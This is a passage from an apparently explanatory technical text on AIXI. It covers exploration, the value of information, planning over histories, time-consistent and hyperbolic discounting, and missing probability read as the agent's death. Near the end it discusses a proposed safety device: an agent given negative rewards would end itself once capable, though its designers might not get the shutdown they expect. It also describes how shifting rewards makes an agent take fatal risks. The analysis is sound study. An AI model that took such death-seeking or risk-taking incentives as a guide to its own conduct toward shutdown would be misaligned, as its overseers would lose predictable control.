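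Whether the agent tries B also depends on the weight of "B pays", which must be above about 3.2% when γ = 0.95 and about 0.7% when γ = 0.99. A more patient agent tests less likely hypotheses, but for every γ below 1 some hypotheses are too unlikely to test. If one of these is true, the agent never finds out, because pressing A gives no evidence about B.

The example also shows how much AIXI's return can depend on how it breaks a tie. At g = 5/9 both buttons have the same expected return, so one version of AIXI may press A and another B. If B does give reward, the version that tries it gets a return of about 1.56 and the other gets about 0.62. If B doesn't, the version that tries it gets about 0.22 and the other still gets about 0.62.

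Aslanides tested how beliefs affect the behavior of an approximation of AIXI in a maze on a 10 × 10 grid, where a single tile dispensed rewards 75% of the time. Two versions of the agent used the same planning rule but started with different beliefs. The first knew that there was only one dispenser and had to learn where it was. The second treated each tile as a separate unknown, with a high initial probability of being a dispenser. Finding one dispenser therefore gave it no reason to think others were less likely, so it kept exploring after it had found the only one and earned less reward on average. The extra exploration was reasonable given its beliefs, but those beliefs were a poor fit for the maze.

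### Why a policy's value is linear and the optimal value is convex

For a fixed policy, the value under the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments:

V_ξ^π(h) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) V_ν^π(h)

This holds because the policy contributes the same factors to a history's probability in every environment. The mixture's distribution over histories is therefore a weighted average of the individual environments' distributions, and an expectation is linear in the probabilities. Hutter states the result for the start of the agent's life, and Leike proves it for any history, with the weights updated on that history.

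In the two-button example, the policy "press B, then press whichever button looks better" has a return of 1 + g under the first hypothesis and 0.4g under the second. Its expected return is 0.3(1 + g) + 0.7 × 0.4g = 0.3 + 0.58g, the same as before.

The optimal value is not linear, because the best policy depends on the beliefs. It satisfies an inequality instead:

V_ξ*(h) ≤ Σ_ν w(ν | h) V_ν*(h)

To prove this, let π be optimal for ξ. By linearity, the left side is the weighted average of the values V_ν^π(h). None of these exceeds V_ν*(h), the best possible value in environment ν, so their average can't exceed the right side.

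The right side is the return the agent would expect if it were about to learn which environment is the true one. With g = 1, an informed agent would earn 2 under the first hypothesis by pressing B twice and 0.8 under the second by pressing A twice, for a weighted average of 1.16. The uninformed agent expects 0.88. The difference, 0.28, is the most return it should give up to learn the truth before its first move.

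If we plot expected return against the weight p of "B pays", again with g = 1, each policy gives a straight line. "Always A" is flat at 0.8, and "B, then the better button" rises from 0.4 at p = 0 to 2 at p = 1. The optimal value at each p is the higher of the two lines, so it is flat up to p = 0.25, where they cross, and rises from there. The maximum of several straight lines is always convex, meaning that it never lies above the straight line between two of its points.

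### Why information is never expected to hurt

Before a percept arrives, the agent expects its weights to stay the same on average. In the example, pressing B will move the weight of "B pays" to 1 with probability 0.3 and to 0 with probability 0.7, which averages to the current weight of 0.3. The optimal value is a convex function of the belief, so its average over these two possible beliefs is at least its value at the current belief. The expected reward at step 2 is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58 with the information and 0.4 without it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses the same argument for decision problems in general, where more informative evidence never lowers the expected value.

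The result is best known from a 1967 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, who proved that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) discusses Hosiasson's 1931 forerunner of the argument. Frank Ramsey had also anticipated it in an unpublished note. The result is intuitive too, because an agent that receives free evidence can still act as if it hadn't, so its best option can't get worse.

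Looking is free only if it doesn't reduce reward and affects the outcome only through the agent's choices. Pressing B to find out what it does isn't free, since it lowers expected reward by 0.1. AIXI's recursion needs no separate rule for such cases, because it includes the lost reward and all other effects of the action in the same expectation.

The guarantee also holds only in expectation, under the agent's own beliefs. Suppose the agent has a single choice to make, and a sign next to B, which reads "reward" or "no reward", is right 90% of the time. If the sign reads "reward", the weight of the first hypothesis rises from 0.3 to about 0.79 and the agent presses B. Otherwise it presses A. Reading the sign raises its expected reward from 0.4 to 0.534. But there is a 7% chance that the sign reads "reward" when B is worthless, in which case the agent gets nothing instead of 0.4. If the agent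 is wrong about how reliable the sign is, reading it can also lower its average reward.

Information has no value to the agent if it can't change the agent's action. In this example, the agent presses A unless the weight of "B pays" is above 0.4, and a sign that is right between 50% and 61% of the time can't raise the weight that far. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, analyse the general case by looking at which actions are optimal at which beliefs. They give conditions under which the first small amount of information has zero, finite or infinite value per unit.

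An agent that judged each observation separately could therefore miss the value of combining them. A sign that is right 60% of the time is useless by itself. But if two such signs err independently and both read "pays", the weight rises to about 0.49, and the agent should press B. Reading both signs raises the expected reward from 0.4 to 0.42. Expectimax includes this gain because it evaluates whole sequences of observations, as long as it looks far enough ahead.

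### Planning over histories instead of states

Recursions of this kind go by the name of Bellman equations, after Richard Bellman, who developed them in the 1950s. The usual version is for MDPs, where the value depends only on the current state s. With geometric discounting and normalised values, it is

V*(s) = max_a [(1 − γ) R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)]

where R(s, a) is the reward and P(s′ | s, a) the probability of moving to state s′. An algorithm called value iteration solves it with a table that has one entry per state. It starts from a guess, computes the right side for every state, enters the results in the table and repeats. The entries converge to the optimal values. As Aslanides notes, this relies on a finite set of states and on geometric discounting, and AIXI assumes neither.

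Searching the tree of histories takes far more computation than value iteration over states. If there are two actions and four percepts, and the last percept is the state, each round of value iteration multiplies 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 transition probabilities by table entries, so 20 rounds take 640 multiplications. The tree of histories grows by a factor of 8 with every step and has about 10^18 branches after 20 steps. In general, a search m steps deep has (|A| · |E|)^m branches, where |A| and |E| are the numbers of actions and percepts. Veness and colleagues call this amount of computation "unacceptable for all but tiny values of m".

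Twenty steps is a short horizon. With γ = 0.95, an agent has to plan 90 steps ahead to cover 99% of the discount weight, which means searching about 10^81 branches even with only four percepts. That is more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. With the 2^65536 possible combinations of an action and a percept Hutter had in mind, even a one-step search is infeasible. These figures count only the branches, and the probabilities ξ assigns to them are uncomputable.

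Storing values in a table wouldn't help, because no history occurs twice. Aslanides's agents therefore plan again at every step. They keep the relevant part of the previous search only if the last percept taught them nothing about the environment. In the two-button example, one could merge all histories that lead to the same weight for "B pays". But *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* states that there is no obvious general way to decide which histories are similar enough to merge.

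Practical approximations sample the tree. Veness and colleagues introduced a method that simulates one possible future at a time. It mostly simulates actions that have done well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried, and it estimates each action's value from the average simulated return. During a simulation it also updates the mixture on the simulated percepts. This preserves the feature that made the two-button agent explore, so an agent using the method chooses to gather information when this would raise the expected reward. The quality of the choices depends on the number of simulations. In Aslanides's maze, even an agent that knew the true environment never found the dispenser with too few simulations per decision.

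Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, avoid the tree with an agent, AIQI, that doesn't simulate the environment. AIQI uses universal induction to predict its own return after each available action, based on the returns that followed its earlier actions. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small fixed probability it chooses a random action so that it explores.

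## Discounting that keeps or breaks earlier plans

AIXI attaches each discount weight to a time step, so a reward's weight stays the same as its step approaches. Economists usually attach the weight to the delay, so a reward n steps away has weight f(n). The weight of step 50 is then f(49) at step 1 and f(1) at step 49. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, illustrates the difference with the pleasure of drinking champagne on 26 September. The weight of that pleasure stays the same as the day approaches if the date matters because it is the drinker's birthday, but will probably rise if the delay matters instead.

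With delay-based weights, an agent can make a plan and later abandon it although nothing unexpected has happened.

### Which weights keep a plan

*General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) covers both schemes by giving the agent a new list of weights at every step. The agent at step k gives the reward of step t the weight d_k(t). The agent is time-consistent if, in every environment and after every history, the policies that are best by its current weights are also the best by its earlier weights. A policy specifies a response to every possible percept, so the agent can act differently after a surprise without changing its plan.

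The Von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms apply to preferences at a single moment, so they don't require time consistency. At every step, an agent could satisfy all four axioms and still contradict its earlier preferences.

Lattimore and Hutter's theorem is that an agent is time-consistent if and only if, for every step k, there is a number α_k > 0 such that

d_k(t) = α_k d_1(t) for all t ≥ k

The agent may therefore multiply all its remaining weights by the same factor, but it may not change their proportions.

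Rescaling multiplies the expected return of every policy by the same positive number, so it doesn't change which policies are best.

Conversely, suppose the proportions change, so that the ratio d(t_2)/d(t_1) for two steps t_1 < t_2 is different at step k than it was at step 1. Take an environment whose only choice, at step k, is between a reward of r at t_1 and a reward of 1 at t_2. The agent prefers the earlier reward exactly when r is above the ratio. If r lies between the old ratio and the new one, the agent at step k rejects what it planned at step 1. If r is above 1, dividing both rewards by r brings them back into range. Plans also conflict when the weight on a step is zero at one planning time and positive at another, because the agent goes from being indifferent to a reward at that step to wanting it, or the reverse.

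For example, suppose steps 5 and 6 have weights of 0.5 and 0.4 at step 1, but 1 and 0.6 once step 5 arrives. The ratio of step 6's weight to step 5's has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6. The agent can choose a reward of 0.7, which lies between these ratios, at step 5 or a reward of 1 at step 6. At step 1 it plans to wait, since 0.4 is more than 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. At step 5 it takes the 0.7, since waiting is now worth only 0.6.

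| Discounting | d_k(t) | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime m | 1 if t ≤ m, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| Geometric | γ^t | Yes |
| Power, β > 1 | t^{−β} | Yes |
| Moving horizon of H steps | 1 if t − k < H, otherwise 0 | No |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | No |

AIXI's weights meet the condition for any discount function, because d_k(t) = γ_t at every step. Dividing the value by Γ_k is only another rescaling.

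### Why delay-based weights must be geometric

If the weights depend only on the delay, then d_k(t) = f(t − k). Applying the theorem at step 2 gives f(t − 2) = α_2 f(t − 1) for all t ≥ 2, or, with n = t − 2,

f(n + 1) = f(n)/α_2

Each extra step of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor γ = 1/α_2, so f(n) = f(0)γ^n, which is geometric discounting. Strotz proved the result for continuous time, where the weight must shrink at a constant percentage rate. Geometric weights fit both schemes because γ^{t−k} equals γ^t times γ^{−k}.

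Writers sometimes omit the restriction to weights that depend on delay. For example, Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, credit Strotz with showing that geometric discounting with a constant factor is the only time-consistent kind. When weights are fixed to dates instead, every discount function is time-consistent.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, distinguish stationarity, time invariance and time consistency, which are easy to confuse. Preferences are stationary if delaying two rewards equally never changes which one the agent prefers. They are time-invariant if the agent ranks rewards at given delays the same way at every date. Stationarity and time invariance together imply time consistency, but an agent can be time-consistent without either, as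 AIXI is with the quadratic weights 1/(t(t+1)). The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz sees some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity. According to *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019), Paul Samuelson introduced geometric discounting in 1937 because it was easy to work with, not as a principle of rationality, and he stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary.

### An agent that postpones for ever

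Lattimore and Hutter show how much an inconsistent agent can lose. In their example, an agent can collect only one reward, at any step it chooses. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on.

An agent with a moving horizon of two steps gives full weight to the current step and the next one, and ignores everything later. At step 1 it plans to collect 2/3 at step 2. When step 2 arrives, the horizon includes step 3, where the agent could collect 3/4 instead, so it waits again. It does the same at every step and earns nothing.

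If an agent with geometric discounting waits t times before it collects, its return is γ^t(t+1)/(t+2), in units of the first step's weight. For γ = 0.9 and t = 0, 1, 2 and 3, this is 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583. The best choice is t = 2, collecting 3/4 at step 3. The table shows what happens when both agents reconsider at each step, with the current step's weight set to 1.

| Current step | Collect now | Two-step agent: collect at the next step | Geometric agent: best later option |
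|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.6075 (at step 3) |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.675 (at step 3) |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.72 (at step 4) |

The geometric agent sticks to step 3 and collects when it gets there.

The two-step agent has a best plan at every step but never carries it out, whereas the undiscounted agent waits forever because no plan is best. The two-step agent's behaviour is bad even by its own changing standards, because at every step it would rather collect the current payment than get nothing. This is a stronger argument against inconsistency than the agent's changes of mind alone.

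Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also have a moving horizon. Lattimore and Hutter think these programs rarely have serious failures of this kind, presumably because few games have such a reward structure.

### How AIXI can become more farsighted

With quadratic weights, AIXI's effective horizon grows in proportion to its age, yet its plans stay the same. The ratio between the weights of two successive steps is γ_{t+1}/γ_t = t/(t+2), which is 1/3 at step 1 and 0.98 at step 99. Offered a reward of 0.9 now or 1 at the next step, the agent takes the 0.9 at step 1 but waits at step 99. It would already have planned at step 1 to wait at step 99, because the ratio between the weights of steps 99 and 100 doesn't depend on when the agent plans. The agent becomes more patient only because the weights fall less steeply at later steps.

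Hutter points out that a designer can't consistently change a geometric agent's patience by adjusting γ as it ages. In an example from Gan and colleagues, the agent can have a reward of 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. With a factor of 0.95, it plans to wait for the 110, which is worth 104.5 when discounted to step 3. If the factor then drops to 0.75, the 110 is worth only 82.5 and the agent takes the 100. Raising the factor from 0.75 to 0.95 would reverse the plan in the other direction. These reversals happen because the new factor applies to the whole future, which changes the relative weights of the steps still to come.

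### Hyperbolic discounting

The best-known inconsistent scheme is hyperbolic discounting, with d_k(t) = 1/(1 + κ(t − k)). A larger κ makes the agent more short-sighted. The sum of these weights diverges, so Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising the denominator to a power slightly above 1.

Economists use hyperbolic weights to explain why many people prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks. Hyperbolic weights with κ = 1 per week produce both preferences. $50 in three weeks is worth 50/4 = 12.5, which is less than 20. When both payments are delayed by three years (156 weeks), the $50 is worth 50/160 ≈ 0.31 and the $20 is worth 20/157 ≈ 0.13. Geometric discounting can't produce both preferences, because three extra weeks always shrink the value by the same factor.

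But a person can give both answers on the same day, so the answers alone don't show that anyone abandons a plan. That depends on what the person chooses three years later. Halevy's experiments in *Time Consistency* (2015) measured stationarity, time invariance and time consistency separately. At least half of the subjects were time-consistent, and a quarter of those made non-stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent subjects had stationary preferences. Hyperbolic preferences aren't stationary, so hyperbolic discounting can't explain why this last group changed their minds. Their preferences must have shifted between the two dates.

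### What a small inconsistency can cost

Real programs round their numbers and cut off their searches, so their weights are rarely exact rescalings of each other. Lattimore and Hutter bound the damage. Let Δ_k be the total change in the weights between step k and step k + 1, counting only the steps still to come:

Δ_k = Σ_{t≥k+1} |d_k(t) − d_{k+1}(t)|

The loss is the expected return of the plan that was best at step 1, minus the expected return of what the agent actually does, both measured with the weights of step 1. It satisfies

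loss ≤ ε + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_{T−1}

where T is the first step from which no policy can expect more than ε of further return, again by the weights of step 1.

The proof replaces the weights one step at a time. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, switching from the weights of step k to those of step k + 1 changes the difference in return between two policies by at most Δ_k. The agent's new plan is at least as good as the old one under the new weights, so the comparison can continue from the new plan. After T − 1 switches, the difference in return is at most ε.

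Suppose a planner uses AIXI's weights γ_t but looks only N steps ahead. When it moves from step k to step k + 1, it starts counting step k + N, so Δ_k = γ_{k+N}. The bound with ε = 0 is then γ_{N+1} + … + γ_{2N}, which is less than Γ_{N+1} and shrinks to zero as N grows. With γ = 0.95 and N = 90, it is about 1% of the total weight. For the agent that always postpones, the bound is 2, which is the agent's entire weight at step 1, so the bound guarantees nothing in that case. Lattimore and Hutter construct cases in which the loss comes close to the bound.

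A low loss measured at step 1 doesn't guarantee good planning later. Under quadratic weights, a 100-step search covers 99% of the weight at step 1 but only about 1% of the remaining weight at step 10,000, so the search has to get deeper as the agent ages.

### An agent that expects its preferences to change

Strotz describes two strategies for an agent that knows its discount weights will change. One is precommitment, in which the agent removes future options or attaches penalties to them. Strotz did this by taking his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although nine would have let him earn interest. The other is consistent planning, in which the agent chooses the best plan among those it will actually follow.

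Lattimore and Hutter model consistent planning as a game with one player per time step. The player at step k controls only that step's action and evaluates the whole future with the weights d_k. A policy is a subgame perfect equilibrium if, after every history, no player could do better by changing only its own action.

In one example, the agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1 and nothing afterwards, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at step 2, or take 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. At step 1, the agent weights the rewards of the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it weights the rewards of the two remaining steps by 3 and 1.

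| Rewards | Return by the weights of step 1 | Remaining return by the weights of step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | – |
| 1, 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

An agent unaware of the coming change continues, expecting 9, and ends up with 5. An agent that foresees the change takes the 4 immediately and gets a return of 8. It could get 9 only if the environment let it commit to a plan at step 1.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium exists in every environment if the weights at each step have a finite sum, but there may be several. The agent that always postpones has two equilibria. In one it collects at every odd step, and in the other at every even step. If the next player will collect, waiting earns more. If it won't, the next reward the agent could count on lies beyond its horizon, so it collects now. The even-step equilibrium gives 2/3 and the odd-step one gives 1/2. Both are better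 than ignoring its own inconsistency, which earns the agent nothing, but the theory doesn't determine which equilibrium the players should choose. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to use time-consistent weights.

Equilibria can also be hard to find. Gan and colleagues show how to construct one when the discount factor changes with age and converges to a limit, except for certain limits. They also show that deciding which first actions an equilibrium allows is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. With a constant factor, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the best policy. In one of their examples, the factor is 0.1 at the first step and 0.8 from then on, and the equilibrium starts with an action that is optimal for neither factor. The impatient first player would like to stay where it is, but its successor would then make a move that gives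 no reward at first. The first player therefore takes a reward of 4 and moves to a place that gives 3 at every step.

### Experiments with a planning agent

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) added general discount functions to AIXIjs, the browser demonstration of AIXI and related agents. The experiment used an approximation of AIµ, the agent that knows its environment, so that learning wouldn't affect the results. At every step the agent could take a reward of 4. If it chose the other action six times in a row, it got nothing for the first five and 1,000 for the sixth. Each run lasted 200 steps. Lamont and colleagues counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier.

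With geometric discounting, the agent always took the small reward for γ up to 0.4 and earned 792 in total. For γ of 0.6 or more, it always took the large reward and earned 33,000. At 0.5 it switched between the two, which Lamont and colleagues attributed to errors in the approximate search. They found no inconsistent actions for any γ.

Lamont and colleagues varied κ from 1 to 3 with hyperbolic discounting. The agent went for the large reward when κ was below 1.8 and took the small one otherwise. At 1.8, it planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then start on the large one. It never started, so all 200 actions were inconsistent. At the other values of κ, the agent kept its plans even though its weights were inconsistent. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees a conflict in at least one environment, not in all of them.

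With power weights t^{−1.01}, the agent took small rewards for about 100 steps, then alternated, and finally pursued only the large reward. It earned 15,412, and Lamont and colleagues detected no inconsistent actions.

The runs show procrastination and growing farsightedness in working software, but the discount weights alone don't explain when they occurred. At κ = 1.8, the sixth step has a weight of 1/10, so starting on the large reward immediately is worth 100, while taking one small reward first is worth about 89. An exact planner would therefore not have procrastinated, and with the power weights it would have pursued the large reward from the first step. The approximate search or another implementation detail must have contributed.

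## Expected return when the predicted probabilities sum to less than one

The recursion for the value function was based on the assumption that the probabilities of the next percepts add up to 1. Under AIXI's universal mixture they always add up to less, because some of its environments may stop producing percepts. An agent that compares actions by expected return has to assign a value to the missing probability, and that value can change which action is best.

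### Why the mixture includes hypotheses that stop

AIXI can't just leave these hypotheses out. Approximating the mixture requires a list of the programs in it, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that no algorithm can tell which programs will keep predicting forever. A program that has output nothing for a million steps may produce its next percept one step later, or never.

No program can list every computable probability distribution over sequences of bits and nothing else. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why with an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam. Suppose such a program existed. A weighted mixture of the listed distributions would then be computable too, and it would learn to predict every computable sequence. But we could build a sequence by computing the mixture's probabilities for the next bit at each step and choosing a bit with a probability of at most 1/2.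 This sequence is computable, yet the mixture never learns to predict it, which contradicts the assumption that the program exists.

Allowing programs that may stop producing output avoids the contradiction. We can list all such programs and approximate the probabilities of their mixture from below. If we knew that the probabilities of the two possible next bits summed to 1, lower bounds on both would eventually determine both to any precision, and we could again build the sequence that causes the contradiction. But the sum falls short of 1 by an unknown amount, so the lower bounds may never show which bit has a probability of at most 1/2. Sterkenburg therefore regards semimeasures mainly as a formal necessity for having a universal mixture that belongs to the class it mixes.

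### How much probability goes missing

The semimeasure loss of ν at a sequence x is the probability of x minus the total probability of its one-symbol continuations:

L_ν(x) = ν(x) − Σ_s ν(xs)

In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, the empty sequence has probability 1 and every sequence of n ≥ 1 bits has probability 2^{−n−1}. The sequences "0" and "1" each have probability 1/4, so half of the probability is lost before the first bit. No more is lost after that, since each 1/4 splits into two 1/8s, and so on.

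For an agent, it is more convenient to express the loss as a share of the history's own probability. After history h and action a, the missing share is

1 − Σ_e ν(e | ha)

If hypotheses with 80% of the weight assign the possible next percepts probabilities that sum to one, and the other 20% predict that no percept follows, the mixture's probabilities for the next percept sum to 0.8, which is 0.2 short of one.

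The missing share of probability usually shrinks with experience, because each new percept eliminates the hypotheses that predicted no percept at that point. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that if the true environment is computable and never stops, the missing share tends to zero with probability 1 along the actions the agent takes. It may remain large for actions the agent never tries.

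After some sequences, almost all the probability is missing from the possible continuations. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) constructs such a sequence for Solomonoff's mixture, the version without actions. We pick a number n and start with the empty sequence. Whenever the approximation shows that one of the two possible continuations has a probability above 2^{−n}, we append the other bit. Each step lowers the sequence's probability by at least 2^{−n}, so the sequence must eventually stop growing. The two continuations of the final sequence z then have a combined probability of at most 2^{1−n}. But z itself has a probability of at least a constant times 1/n², because the number n is enough to describe it. For n = 30, that is a constant times 1/900, compared with at most about two in a billion for the two continuations combined.

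### Rewards earned before a stop

If a history stops after step 5, the agent has already received five rewards. The recursive value function keeps them. Written out from the first step, it multiplies each reward by the probability of reaching that reward:

V_rec = (1/Γ_1) Σ_{k=1}^{∞} Σ_{e_{1:k}} γ_k r_k · ν(e_{1:k} || a_{1:k})

where the actions are the ones the policy takes. Hutter's 2005 book used a different formula for agents with an endless life, now called the iterative value function:

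V_it = (1/Γ_1) lim_{m→∞} Σ_{e_{1:m}} (γ_1 r_1 + … + γ_m r_m) · ν(e_{1:m} || a_{1:m})

This formula multiplies the whole sum of rewards by the probability of reaching step m, so rewards from a history that stops earlier are not counted. The expectimax formulas with a single long product of probabilities also have this form. According to Leike and Hutter, the form arose as a natural adaptation of minimax search, the standard method for games such as chess. The two formulas agree whenever the probabilities add up to 1.

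Leike and Hutter illustrate the difference between the iterative and recursive value functions with a choice between two actions. Action α gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action β gives a reward of 0.01, and the environment continues forever but gives no further reward. The iterative value of α is 0, so an agent that maximises iterative value chooses β. The recursive value of α is a hundred times that of β. Only the recursive version maximises expected reward in environments that can end, and it also makes a nearly optimal version of AIXI easier to approximate.

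The iterative value counts only histories in which the agent survives forever, so Leike and Hutter describe it as conditioning on surviving forever. Unlike ordinary conditioning, however, the formula doesn't divide by the probability of survival. Suppose an action leads to a reward of 1 at every step with probability 1/2, and otherwise ends the interaction immediately. Ordinary conditioning on survival would give the action a value of 1, but the iterative and recursive formulas both give it 1/2.

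### Missing probability as the chance of death

Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. A policy chooses an action in response to a history that ends in a percept, so if no percept arrives, the policy has nothing to respond to and the interaction ends.

Another way to model death is as a state the agent can never leave. Martin and colleagues prove that the two models are equivalent for an agent that maximises the recursive value. We can add a new "death percept" with reward 0 to any environment μ with missing probability. After each history and action, the death percept gets the missing probability, and once it has appeared it repeats for ever. The probabilities now sum to 1. Each death percept contributes γ_k × 0 = 0 to the return, so every policy has the same value as before.

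AIXI therefore behaves as if it received a reward of 0 at every step after death, although its definition assigns no reward to death. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no outcome is worse than death. An agent that knows its environment will never take an action that is certain to end the interaction if another action has a positive value. But it will risk death for a higher expected return. It prefers a 60% chance of receiving 1 at every step, with immediate death otherwise, to a certain 0.5 at every step.

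If all rewards are negative, the best outcome for the agent is to stop. An agent that receives a reward of −1 at every step has a value of −1 while it continues and 0 if it stops, so it takes any action that is certain to end the interaction. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety measure, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of growing more powerful. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

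### Adding a constant to every reward

Shifting the rewards can change the agent's behaviour even when none of them are negative. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions and discount weights γ_t = 2^{−t}, which sum to 1. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2, and otherwise the interaction ends before the reward is given. These rewards lie outside the usual range, but dividing both by 2 would bring them within it without affecting any comparison.

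Always choosing action 1 gives

1 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1

Always choosing action 2 gives the reward of step t only if the agent survives t risks, which has probability 2^{−t}. The value is

2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

At any single step the two actions have the same expected reward, since half of 2 is 1. Action 1 has the higher expected return because it preserves all the later rewards.

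Now add a constant c to both rewards. An agent that always takes action 1 collects the constant at every step, which raises its value by c. An agent that always takes action 2 collects it only while it survives, which raises its value by c/3:

always action 1: 1 + c

always action 2: 2/3 + c/3

The two values are equal at c = −1/2, and action 2 is better below that.

| Constant c | Rewards of actions 1 and 2 | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better |
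|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 | Action 1 |
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.667 | Action 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.333 | Action 2 |
| −3 | −2 and −1 | −2 | −0.333 | Action 2 |

Mixing the actions over time doesn't help, except to match the same value at the tie.

The row for c = −1 is the most worrying in practice, because a designer whose rewards run from 1 to 2 might subtract 1 to bring them into AIXI's usual range of 0 to 1. That turns a cautious agent into one that takes a 50% risk of ending at every step, even though it looks like a change of units. Halving the rewards would have brought them into range safely. Leike and Hutter therefore allow adding constants only in environments whose probabilities add up to 1.

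### Utilities for histories that stop

This does not contradict the Von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, under which adding a constant to a utility function is guaranteed to preserve the agent's preferences only if every outcome receives the same constant. The next table lists the outcomes of always choosing action 2.

| Rewards received before the stop | Probability | Return | Change after adding c to every reward |
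|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | c/2 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1.5 | 3c/4 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1.75 | 7c/8 |

The pattern continues, and the probability of never stopping is zero. Histories that stop early receive the constant c fewer times, so the shifted rewards define a different utility function. To keep the preferences unchanged, the designer would also have to add c for every step after a stop. Always choosing action 2 would then be worth 2/3 + c, and action 1 would still be worth more for every c.

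Wyeth and Hutter generalize the table's approach by extending the set of outcomes to include every finite history at which the interaction might stop, as well as the unending histories. They prove that a semimeasure whose total probability is 1 determines exactly one ordinary probability distribution P on this larger set that fits the stopping interpretation. The probability that the interaction stops exactly at x is the semimeasure loss at x, P(x) = L_ν(x). In the earlier example with bits, P assigns 1/2 to the empty sequence and spreads the other 1/2 evenly over the infinite sequences.

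If stopping counts as an outcome, every policy is again a lottery whose probabilities sum to 1, so the Von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem applies with a utility function defined on both stopped and unending histories. The recursive value is the special case in which a stopped history's utility is the return collected before stopping. AIXI therefore satisfies the axioms under its own mixture too.

The axioms don't determine how good or bad stopping is. Suppose the designer of the perilous environment treats every step after a stop as if it gave reward d. On average, two thirds of the discount weight falls after the stop, so always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3 + 2d/3. The agent prefers action 1 if d is below 1/2 and action 2 if d is above it. The death reading sets d to 0, a substantive choice that is implicit in the usual notation.

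### What survival teaches the agent

So far the agent has known its risks, but AIXI has to learn them, and it can't learn from its own death. Let μ be an environment with a 10% risk of stopping at every step, and let μ_norm be the same environment with that risk removed and the other probabilities scaled up to add to 1. Each percept is 0.9 times as probable under μ as under μ_norm, so each step the agent survives multiplies the weight of μ relative to μ_norm by 0.9. After 50 steps, this ratio is about 0.5% of its initial value.

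The ratio falls this way even if μ is the true environment. Only a stop could be evidence for μ, and after a stop the agent no longer updates. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect. The update is correct by Bayes' rule, since survival is more likely where there is no risk. But if the risk is real, every agent that has survived for long underestimates it and behaves less and less like an agent that knows the environment.

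In a computable but risky environment, AIXI's estimate of the chance of stopping provably tends to zero along the actions it takes. This result is of little use for an agent that faces a 10% risk of stopping at every step, because that agent is certain to stop eventually. It matters for environments where the risk falls fast enough to leave some chance of never stopping.

AIXI can keep believing that some actions would kill it. Suppose one action is always safe and another leads off a cliff. If the agent's rewards are positive and it expects the cliff to be fatal, it never jumps. As long as it takes the safe action, the hypotheses that the cliff is fatal and that it is harmless predict the same percepts. Their relative weights therefore never change, and the agent continues to believe that jumping would kill it.

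### Doubts about the death reading

Martin and colleagues' theorems assume that missing probability means death and show what follows. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability and death tend to coincide, and Wyeth repeats in *AIXI with general utility functions*, a note on the paper, that nobody has sufficiently justified the interpretation.

The sequence z from Lattimore and colleagues' construction gives good reason to doubt that missing probability indicates danger. Nearly all of z's probability goes missing, but the construction refers only to the number n and the mixture itself. A program can stop producing output because its calculation never finishes, and the world it was describing may still continue.

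Sterkenburg raises a more basic objection to the related idea that missing probability stands for the end of the universe. Supporters of universal prediction say we can translate any prediction problem into a sequence of bits. If so, we could also encode a possible ending in the sequence, and a hypothesis could predict that ending with ordinary probabilities.

This doubt also affects the proposed safety device. An agent with negative rewards looks for histories after which its hypotheses predict no further percepts. If those aren't the histories in which its hardware is destroyed, it may not shut down when its designers expect it to.

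### Missing probability as ignorance

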